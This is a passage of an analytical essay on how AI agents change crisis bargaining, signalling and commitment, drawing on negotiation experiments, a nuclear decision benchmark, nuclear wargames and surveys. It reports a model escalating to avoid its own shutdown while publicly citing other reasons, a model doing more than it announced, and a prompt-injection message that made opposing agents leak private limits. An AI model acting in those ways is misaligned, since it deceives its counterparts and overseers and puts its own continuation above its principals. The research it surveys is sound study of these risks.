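An AI system's resolve could mean what its principal stands to lose, what it was instructed to hold out for, or a disposition it acquired in training. These often differ, so an adversary needs to distinguish between them.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, separated the principal's stakes from the agent's instructions. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play buyers and sellers in 9,840 negotiations over the quantity and price of a supply contract. Each prompt included a discount factor, which states how much a deal in the next round is worth compared with the same deal now. In bargaining theory, the more patient side gets better terms because it loses less by waiting. A human negotiator's patience depends on what delay costs, but a firm can give its agent any discount factor it likes. The discount factors explained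 90% of the variation in the split that the experimental settings produced.

That is strong evidence that instructions can set an agent's resolve, but both agents knew both discount factors. A seller that knows the buyer is patient has a reason to concede early, whereas a secret instruction to be patient could work only through what the agent did during the negotiation.

Training also affects how models divide the gains from a bargain. When Liang and Xu had copies of the same model bargain with each other under a common prompt, buyers took on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The stakes and instructions were the same, so the difference must come from how the companies built their models. Greater capability did not remove the difference. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models,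 the smallest share of any seller in those pairings.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) appears to show that instructions hardly matter. Sixty-nine of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them, with no human involvement once trading began. Some employees told their agents to negotiate hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their goods sold, their sale price or what the agents paid. The choice of model had a clearer effect. In one case, Opus 4.5 sold a broken bicycle for $65, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 sold it to the same buyer for $38.

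The two results could both hold if agents follow numbers in their instructions more closely than adjectives. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given their agents. The trial was also small enough to have missed a modest effect of tone, and a much larger experiment did find one. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran 180,098 negotiations between agents whose instructions came from 278 competitors, and used GPT-4.5 to score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. When dominant agents reached a deal, they claimed more of the value.

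Principals may not know how firm their own agents are. Anthropic ran four versions of its market and asked participants to rank their results without telling them which model had represented them. Of the 28 people whom Haiku represented in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. They rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. In Fearon's account, B knows its own resolve and hides it from A, but if B is a government that delegates bargaining to a model, it may be nearly as uncertain about its own resolve as A is.

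### Whether the same model gives the same answer

The bargaining model also assumes that B's type stays fixed during the crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, most directly tests whether an AI system has a stable type. Experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the AI system advises and adding sentences to the text. They put each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 responses.

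In the escalation scenarios, the model recommends one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its responses, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its responses, and Claude never did.

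The models often changed their answers when they received the same prompt again.

| Model | All five answers identical | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
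| All models | 43% | 24% |

The overall figure of 43% is less bad than it sounds, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give five identical answers in only 0.85⁵ = 44% of cases. The researchers also shuffled the options before every run and used a temperature of 1, which leaves a good deal of randomness in a model's choice of words. A military user could get more repeatable answers by lowering the temperature. That would not stop changes in wording from altering models' decisions, as they did in the earlier work on military crises that Jensen and colleagues cite.

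The 24% is more worrying, because an adversary cares far more about whether B will make a nuclear threat than about which conventional step B prefers. For DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so much of its apparent aggressiveness is inconsistency.

Suppose B leaves its reply to a system with this kind of inconsistency, one that acts like a resolute B in 40% of runs and like a weaker B in 60%. A's calculation is unchanged, so it still demands 0.9. But A can no longer reduce the 40% risk by learning more about B, because the reply isn't settled until the system answers. B's own government doesn't know it either, so even a completely honest B could not tell A which reply to expect.

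An adversary could learn how likely a model is to respond in a given way. In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly, so each model has a recognisable average tendency even though its individual answers vary.

Some of the variation also depends on things an adversary can see, such as which country the model is advising. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Claude was the exception and chose them most often for France and Pakistan. Part of this variation may be sensible, since nuclear states have different doctrines. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. A knows who B is, so A can allow for this effect by testing the model in B's role.

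A cannot do the same with framing, because it may never see how B's officials describe the crisis. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The rate of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five. These effects are smaller than the effect of the acting state, but the researchers tried only a couple of framings, and an official who wanted a particular answer could try many more.

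The evidence for a consistent disposition comes mainly from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), which used the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but both score more if they cooperate than if they both defect. Over repeated rounds, a player can punish defection or reward cooperation. In seven tournaments, language models played each other and ten fixed strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. The tournaments produced almost 32,000 decisions with written reasons. Payne and Alloui-Cros also varied the chance that a match would end after each round.

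Payne and Alloui-Cros report that each company's models kept a distinctive style, or "strategic fingerprint". Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models continued to cooperate even when doing so ruined their results. Anthropic's model was the quickest to restore cooperation after a betrayal, though it took part in only one tournament. The models were small and are now old, and each tournament ran only once.

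These results are compatible with the benchmark's, because a model can have a persistent average style and still give unpredictable individual answers. It is less clear whether that style carries over to other kinds of decision. Claude was the most forgiving model in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it crossed the tactical threshold more often than either rival in Payne's nuclear games. In the benchmark, it never recommended nuclear use. These were three different versions of Claude, so the change could come from the version or from the task. Even within the benchmark, Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. To predict a model's behaviour in a crisis, an adversary would have to test the right version in a similar scenario.

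### Whether an adversary can inspect it

If B relies on a commercial model, A can probably buy access to the same one. A could then run the model through the same crisis a thousand times in an afternoon, which no intelligence service has ever been able to do with a foreign leader. From those runs, A could estimate how often the model refuses a given demand to within about three percentage points. A could also start from published data, since the benchmark's prompts and responses are public.

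Suppose such testing identifies B's type correctly 90% of the time. At q = 0.6, A would otherwise gamble by demanding 0.9, but now A makes that demand only when the test indicates a weaker B. War follows only if B is resolute and the test is wrong, so the risk of war falls from 40% to 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%.

But better information can also cause a war. At q = 0.4, A would demand 0.7 without the test, with no risk of war. With the test, a result indicating a weaker B raises A's estimate from 0.4 to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86, and A demands 0.9. The risk of war is then 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. A is still right to use the test, because its expected payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.76. Whether inspection makes war less likely therefore depends partly on what A would have done without it.

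The 90% is an assumption, and testing a commercial model would probably be less accurate. A may not know which model B uses and would not normally see the instructions B gives it. Liang and Xu's results suggest that those instructions could outweigh many other factors. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system with its own prompts, documents and tools may behave differently from the models they tested. B could also train the model further on secret material. The developer might also release an update overnight, in which case A's thousand runs would have tested a system that B no longer uses.

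An informal experiment suggests that testing a close relative of the deployed model could mislead A badly. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy an enemy missile battery, which would save 1,000 of their own civilians and kill 1,000 on the other side. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the United States against China, it struck in 10 of 12 runs. When it led China against the United States in the same scenario, it never struck. The effect was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, although all three models come from the same company and generation. The samples are small and the results were published on a personal website, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

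Fitoussi also found that the models' explanations were a poor guide to their choices. Claude never mentioned the enemy's nationality as a reason. As the United States, it argued that a strike was proportionate because it would kill no more people than it saved, but as China, it argued that equal numbers made a strike hard to justify. In another scenario, xAI's Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs when de-escalating would lead to its permanent shutdown. It usually mentioned staying in command in its private reasoning, but publicly it cited the danger of escalation under human control. If that result holds up, a system's resolve could also come from an interest of its own, which an adversary would miss by studying only the principal's stakes and instructions.

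AI agents may reveal much more about their limits than their explanations suggest. In a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, an entry called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponent a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked for three offers, from the opening offer to the best and final one, and promised that the other side would not see the answers. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), this tricked opposing agents into revealing private information. Inject+Voss did better than any other agent at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 4% in opposing agents' ratings, which suggests that such a tactic could be hard to repeat with the same counterpart.

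In principle, a leak of this kind reduces the risk of war because A learns what B will accept, although a weaker B loses the share it would have kept by bluffing. But A might not be able to trust the leak, because B's government would still have an incentive to misrepresent its limit and could do so by deceiving its own agent. It could tell the agent that the limit is 0.7 when it would really concede 0.9. The agent would then reveal a false limit without intending to deceive, and A would find no sign of a lie however carefully it questioned the agent.

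So AI probably makes the general tendencies of a state's decision-making easier to study, while leaving the instructions and the final choice hidden. AI could reduce private information further if B showed A the instructions and let A confirm that the system was running them, but that would be a commitment, which raises other problems.

### Bargaining with private limits

Researchers have not run a crisis experiment in which language models hold secret costs of war and can settle on any division. The closest substitute is trade, where each side has a reservation value, the worst terms it will accept. This value corresponds to the 0.7 or 0.9 that B would concede. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI negotiators, treats private reservation values as the standard way to model bargaining. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out that private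 values leave each party unsure whether any price would be acceptable to both.

AI agents in these experiments seldom fail to agree. In Liang and Xu's study, only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was, yet 98.9% of negotiations ended in a contract. The agents took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for players who reason perfectly from what they know. Each round of delay shrank the value of the deal, so the parties lost between 21% and 34% of what they could have gained together. The same delay would be more dangerous in a crisis, where both sides may be moving military forces while they talk.

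A negotiation can also fail by ending in an agreement that one side should have refused. Among the weakest models in the study, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this failure more directly. A buyer with a private budget and a seller with a private cost bargained over real products such as cars and electronics. Some budgets were 20% below the seller's cost, so no deal could satisfy both sides and they should have walked away. Across all budgets, the small Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. When the buyer's budget was below cost, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss almost 18.5% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini sold at a loss in 0.3% of cases but exceeded its budget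 as a buyer in 3%.

In the model of A and B, an agent like this would sometimes give up 0.95 of the prize even when it would lose less by fighting. An adversary that noticed this would have a reason to demand more than 0.9. If the other government then switched to a better AI model, that larger demand could lead to a fight.

In the other common failure, some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its final offer, until the negotiation reached its 30-round limit. Zhu and colleagues saw this mostly in weak models with low budgets. Such an agent neither accepts nor rejects the terms, and an opponent could easily mistake its persistence for resolve.

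Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them as soon as the seller asked. The seller then aimed for that figure, and some buyers paid more than the list price. Buyers with generous budgets also bargained less, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than that of the buyers who bargained hardest. If agents behaved the same way in a crisis, telling one how far it may retreat could make it retreat further.

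The competition is the closest parallel to A's gamble. Vaccaro and colleagues found that dominant agents, like an A that demands 0.9, earned more when they reached a deal but caused more breakdowns. Warm agents earned less per deal but reached deals more often, which more than made up for their weaker terms over all negotiations. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered. MIT Sloan reports that its opponents walked away so often that it struggled to claim any value.

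Breakdowns were also more common in the competition than in Liang and Xu's study. In an earlier analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, the agent with the best combined results, which used step-by-step reasoning to prepare, reached agreement 81% of the time, among the highest rates of any agent. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different, but agents may plausibly agree less often when people who want to win write their instructions, which is how governments would use them.

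None of these experiments involves force. The only threat is to walk away, which means losing a sale. Even with so little at stake, language models may settle more readily than people would, since Liang and Xu cite work that found them more inclined to agree. Payne's games allowed much worse threats. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of his results, a threat in those games was more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. GPT-5.2 was in both Liang and Xu's negotiations and Payne's games. It belonged to a group of models that almost always reached a deal over supplies, and to another group that never chose a concession in a nuclear crisis. A good record in commercial bargaining is therefore very weak evidence that a model would settle a crisis.

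## Signals that are meant to be costly

A government that would back down can still claim to be resolute, so one that would fight has to prove it by doing something that a government without resolve would be unwilling to copy. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways to do this. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to carry out a threat. Fearon's example of such a penalty is audience costs, the punishment that voters or other groups at home inflict on a leader who backs down.

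Both methods work only if the cost matters to whoever decides. Who bears that cost is less clear when an AI system makes the threat or when the forces at risk are uncrewed.

### Paying now or paying later

Suppose B holds territory that A could seize. A would take it if B gave way, but would rather leave it alone than fight for it. B would win a war with probability 0.4, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.3 whether it won or lost. A resolute B values the territory at 1, so fighting is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is better than the 0 it gets by giving way. A weak B values the territory at 0.5, so fighting is worth 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.1, and it would give way.

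A cannot tell whether B is weak or resolute, but B can spend an amount k on a visible deployment before A decides whether to attack. If A attacks unless B deploys, a weak B will pay up to 0.5, the value of keeping the territory. A resolute B will pay up to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because without the deployment it would have to fight. A deployment that costs between 0.5 and 0.9 therefore identifies a resolute B, even if it does not improve B's chances in a war. If the deployment costs only 0.3, both types buy it and A learns nothing.

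This works because the resolute B wants the territory more. If both types valued it equally and differed only in how much they would lose by fighting, the weak type would gain more from keeping A away, so it would be willing to sink any cost that the resolute type would. Sinking costs is therefore a better way to show how much a state wants something than how well it could endure a war.

Tying hands works differently. B publicly promises to defend the territory, and its leader will suffer a penalty a for breaking the promise. Giving way is now worth −a instead of 0, so B fights if

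value of fighting > −a

Fighting is worth −0.1 to the weak B. If the penalty for breaking its promise to fight is 0.05, B still gives way, but if the penalty is 0.2, B fights. The promise has then made a weak B behave like a resolute one, rather than revealing that B was resolute all along. If A believes the promise and stays away, B neither fights nor incurs the penalty.

The promise is risky because A may be more willing to fight than B thought. If there is a 20% chance that A will attack anyway, the weak B gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.38 on average by making the promise, and 0 by staying silent. So B makes the promise, and one time in five it ends up in a war that it would have avoided by giving way. In Fearon's models, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Leaders in these models never bluff with either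 kind of signal, meaning that they never send a signal and then fail to respond to a challenge.

Real military moves often combine the two. Calling up reservists costs the government money it will not get back and makes backing down more embarrassing.

Political scientists disagree about how much audience costs matter in real crises. In Michael Tomz's 2007 survey experiments, Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out. But in a 2011 study of past crises, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard concluded that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to commit them to act, and that the public cares more about the policy than about whether it matches the leader's words. The historical record is hard to interpret because, if audience costs are real, leaders will avoid threats they might have to withdraw, and historians will seldom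 see those costs imposed.

### Who pays for an AI system's threat

Suppose B's government lets an AI agent issue its threats. The model loses no office, money or friends if a threat turns out to be empty. Its operator could create a penalty by telling it that any retreat counts as failure, and this might well make it more stubborn. In Fitoussi's informal test, one model escalated almost every time when de-escalating would have led to its own shutdown. But A would have to know about the instruction for it to make B's threats more credible, and B would still not be committed if it could privately delete the instruction before the next message.

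The government is more likely to pay. Voters may hold it responsible for its software's threats, just as they would for an ambassador's. However, it has a new excuse, since it can claim that the system exceeded its instructions. Suppose only a share s of the usual blame reaches the leader. B then fights if

value of fighting > −s × a

In the example, a penalty of 0.2 was enough to make the weak B fight. If s is 0.4, the penalty falls to 0.08 and the weak B gives way again. A would hear the same threat but should believe it less. Blame could also increase if voters think it reckless to let software make threats at all. Researchers could estimate s by repeating Tomz's experiment with a threat made by an AI agent.

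In some cases, neither an agent nor its principal loses much by sending a warning. An agent can send a thousand warnings for the price of the computing time, and if A cannot tell whom the agent represents, A has no principal to hold to the threat. A might still learn from such warnings what B objects to, but would learn almost nothing about whether B would fight.

Sinking costs can also fail as a signal when an AI system orders the deployment. B's government still pays, but A learns something from the price only if whoever ordered the deployment weighed it against the value of the territory. Suppose a weak B tells its system to keep the territory and sets no budget, and the system spends 0.6 to protect something worth 0.5. If A takes this as proof of resolve, it backs off, although B would have yielded if challenged. If A knows how the system works, it ignores the deployment, and a resolute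 B with the same system can no longer prove its resolve by deploying.

### Risking crews and risking machines

States have long stationed soldiers where an attack would kill them. A small garrison on an ally's border cannot stop an invasion, but if its soldiers were killed, the government that sent them would find it hard to stay out of the war. This way of tying hands depends on how a government reacts to losing people.

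Governments seem to react much less to losing machines than to losing people. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American naval drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States retaliated with a cyberattack. These incidents differed in other ways too, so they cannot show how much the absence of a crew mattered.

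*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), which describes both incidents, tested this directly. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played an American military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in an American ally's airspace. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was a small plane whose crew of four had died.

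All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike. The four that lost a drone instead chose diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. For such a small experiment, this is fairly strong evidence that the type of aircraft mattered. If it had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that those were the three that lost a crew.

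Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They favoured harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot survived. Deaths therefore cannot explain the whole difference, and officers seem to regard an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself.

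The loss of a drone still mattered to the players. Three of the four drone teams discussed what a weak response would do to America's reputation. They wanted to prevent further attacks but thought a strike would be disproportionate. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

That restraint makes a shootdown less dangerous but also makes the drone a weaker signal. An adversary that expects little retaliation has less reason to leave the drone alone, and in another of his wargames, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot drones down. States are also more willing to use drones, according to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an MIT SHASS article about his later book. The overall risk of war therefore depends on both the number of missions and the risk of each one. A state that flies three times as many missions because they carry no crew lowers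 its total risk only if the risk of each mission falls by more than two thirds.

The experiment has limits. Its players were American military staff facing a fictional adversary, and elected leaders would think more about public opinion. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if an adversary keeps shooting drones down, especially when a state has few of them. People piloted the drones remotely, so the experiment shows how planners react to losing a machine, but not how they would react if the machine's own decision had caused the crisis.

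*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) is an exploratory study of conventional conflicts involving systems that make more of their own decisions. It included a wargame in which players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces. The study suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits Lin-Greenberg's findings, but also that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker security commitment. Both could be true if adversaries mainly consider what a state would do after an attack, while allies mainly consider whether its forces are still there.

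The players also changed the autonomy settings of their systems to show resolve and commitment. In theory this ties the owner's hands, because a system permitted to fire by itself leaves the owner less chance to back down. Automated retaliation ties them further. But an adversary cannot see a setting as it can see a ship, and the owner may be able to change it back within seconds. The owner would have to prove what the setting was and that it would stay that way.

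The setting also has real effects, so it is risky for a government that only wants to look determined. In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A leader can decide not to act on an empty verbal threat, but may not get that chance after delegating the response. These lessons come from a single game, so it makes sense to treat them as possibilities to test. Lin-Greenberg's result is firmer because only the aircraft differed between his teams.

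### What happened to signals in Payne's games

The most detailed records of language models making threats come from Payne's nuclear tournament. For every turn, Payne compared the action a model had announced with the action it took. The last three rows of the table group Claude's turns by its position on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is strategic nuclear war.

| | Matched its announcement | Went further | Did less |
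|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude, low-level actions (below 200) | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Claude, mid-level actions (200 to 500) | 27% | 70% | 3% |
| Claude, high-level actions (above 500) | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Payne interprets Claude's pattern as a deliberate strategy of earning trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it later. The figures fit that account, but his scale probably exaggerates the contrast between low and high stakes. He counts an action as a match if it is within 50 points of the announcement. All the conventional options lie between 3 and 100, so a model could announce military exercises (40), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still be counted as doing what it announced. Most of the nuclear options are more than 50 points from their neighbours, so a difference of even one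 step counts as a mismatch. If he used the same rule for the breakdown by level, Claude would look more reliable at the bottom of the scale even if it always misstated its plans by one step.

Sorting the turns by the action taken has a similar effect. The hottest days of a month are usually hotter than forecast, even when the forecaster has no bias, and a model's most aggressive actions will likewise tend to exceed its announcements. The overall averages avoid this problem and still differ between the models. Claude's actions averaged 27 points above its announcements, while GPT-5.2's averaged 8 points below.

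Opponents rated both Claude and GPT-5.2 as highly credible in about half of their assessments, but gave Gemini that rating in only 21%. They noticed that Gemini was unreliable, but their ratings barely distinguished Claude, which tended to do more than it announced, from GPT-5.2, which tended to do less. In a crisis, that difference matters more than the overall rate of honesty, because an opponent who expects Claude to do less than it announces will prepare for too little.

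A player saw its opponent's announcement only on the next turn, when it could also see what the opponent had done. Announcements could therefore build a reputation, but they came too late to work as warnings that might persuade a player to stop before its opponent acted.

Payne also counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the following turn in 27% of cases. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, but their success rates were similar, at 27% and 29%. Payne argues that opponents learned to discount what GPT-5.2 said because it habitually threatened without acting, but these rates do not show that this hurt it, at least in the short term. Claude's rate is based on only about ten successes.

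Nuclear actions were no more persuasive. The de-escalation rate was 25% across 268 actions at any nuclear level. For actions at or above the tactical threshold, the rate is 18% in Payne's main text but 14% (four of 28) in an appendix. The difference is trivial, since one more case of de-escalation would have brought the appendix figure to 18%.

These percentages don't measure the effect of the threats, because Payne does not report how often players de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. A rate of 10% would suggest that the threats helped, and a rate of 40% would suggest that they backfired. Even that comparison could mislead if the models made more threats when a crisis was already severe.

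The results don't test Fearon's theory well either. A costly signal has to hurt the sender, but Payne's rules reward escalation, so a nuclear strike in his game is more like a gain than a sacrifice. An opponent could reasonably try to match it without learning anything about what the attacker would be willing to lose.

The games in which a model played against itself give no reason to think that credibility speeds up escalation, though Payne bases a broader claim on them, that conflict speeds up when both sides find each other credible. Two copies of Claude, both highly credible, made their first nuclear move on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible by his measure, but their game lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, whose credibility was low, made their first nuclear move on turn 1. Each model played itself only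 once, and the three games used different scenarios.

Being believed seems to protect a player only if the adversary believes that it will resist. In the games without a deadline, opponents often believed that GPT-5.2 would do what it said, but this didn't protect it because it reliably held back. Claude took advantage of that restraint and won all three such games between them.

An AI system could also signal less resolve than its government has. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI system each played the American National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The humans raised the stakes to show that they were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This was a single exercise with an older system, so it is weak evidence about current models. But a government that is willing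 to fight could invite an attack if it let such a system choose its signals.

### Signals an adversary can still use

Expensive moves remain informative if the people who pay for them also approve them. When a government sends a large part of its navy to a disputed strait, A can assume that someone compared the expense with what was at stake, even if software suggested the move. A should give more weight to evidence of that approval than to the wording of the threat. B's leader can provide such evidence by repeating the system's threat in public, which removes the excuse that the software acted alone and brings s back towards 1.

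A government can still use drones to show how much it is willing to spend, but risking them does little to limit its later choices. Losing a drone costs money and leaves fewer for the next mission, so a state that keeps risking a small fleet is making a real sacrifice. But the loss does not create the same pressure to retaliate as the death of a crew. If B wants A to believe that an attack would bring B into a war, sending more drones may not substitute for sending a few soldiers.

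If one version of an AI model has followed through on its warnings many times, A has some reason to take the next warning seriously. But that reputation applies only to that version under particular instructions. B can replace the model overnight, and another government may be using the same model with different aims. A human leader who breaks a promise carries that record into later crises, whereas a government can replace a discredited agent with one that has no record.

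A's software can also misread a signal from B. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. If A relies on a system that counts ships and aircraft but does not account for why B might have moved them, the system could mistake a deployment meant as a warning for preparation for an attack. B would then have paid for a deployment that made A more likely to strike first.

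## Commitment by handing the response to a machine

A leader who has made a public promise can still break it and accept the penalty. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, pointed out that a side can make a threat stronger by giving up the option to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car while the other is watching, the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

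Governments find it hard to commit themselves fully to a military response. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that a government can put its missiles on high alert, threaten in public or authorise junior officers to launch, but a person must still decide to fire. That person knows firing would be ruinous, so an adversary can hope they won't. An automated response seems to take away that hope. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

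### A game of chicken

Suppose two sides in a crisis, A and B, can each hold their position or yield. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A holds | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by holding if B yields, which gives A 4 instead of 3, and by yielding if B holds, which gives A 1 instead of 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which only A holds and one in which only B holds, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other.

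There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. If B holds with probability h, A's average payoffs are

yielding: 3(1 − h) + 1 × h = 3 − 2h

holding: 4(1 − h) + 0 × h = 4 − 4h

These are equal when h is one half. By symmetry, each side holds half the time, so disaster occurs in a quarter of plays. Each side gets 2 on average, less than the 3 it would get if both yielded.

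Suppose A hands its decision to a machine that always holds, and B sees this before choosing. B gets 0 by holding and 1 by yielding, so it yields and A gets 4. But if B has also switched on such a machine and neither side has seen the other's, both machines will hold as designed, and disaster is certain, with each side getting 0.

The threat can work even if B doubts it. Suppose B thinks the machine is real with probability r, and that A will yield if it isn't. B gets 4 − 4r by holding and 3 − 2r by yielding, so it yields once r is above one half. A worse disaster lowers this threshold. If the payoff for disaster is −8 instead of 0, B gets 4 − 12r by holding, and yields once r is above one tenth. A bluff could therefore work too, especially when the threatened disaster is nuclear.

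### How people respond to an automated nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this kind of threat on British voters and Members of Parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin has threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

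Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024, showing each person one version of the threat. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 MPs, who read both versions in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controls.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% for both) |
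| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the threat that Putin controlled. Many were still willing to defy it, and support for a NATO attack stayed between 42% and 47%.

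The results for MPs are harder to explain, because they became more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make people back down by making the threat more believable. The researchers suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to retreat. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test either. The MPs could also compare the two versions, which may have led some of them to guess what the researchers were looking for.

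The accident results raise another problem with such a threat. NATO has a reason to stay out only if staying out is safer than attacking. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived risk of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO attacked, but it also raised the perceived risk of an accident by about 13 points even if NATO did nothing. Taken at face value, these answers imply that automation made staying out no safer relative to attacking. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might still encourage the target to back down, which would make sense if people expect Russia to switch the system off once it gets its way.

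Automating the threat seemed to provoke little extra hostility toward Russia among the British public. In *Out of the Loop*, a preprint by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), people did not feel significantly more threatened by the automated system than by Putin's own threat, or want significantly more military spending because of it. But their attitudes were already so hostile that they had little room to harden. Compared with a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons, the automated threat did increase the public's sense of threat and support for military spending. The backlash may therefore come mostly from threatening nuclear war openly.

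These surveys measure what people think they would support in an imaginary crisis. A prime minister who might lose a city could choose differently, and would also have military advice and allies to consider. The surveys cover only one country and one adversary with a history of nuclear threats. Respondents also knew from their own intelligence agencies that the system was on, which would be the most difficult thing to establish in a real crisis.

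### The Soviet Perimeter system

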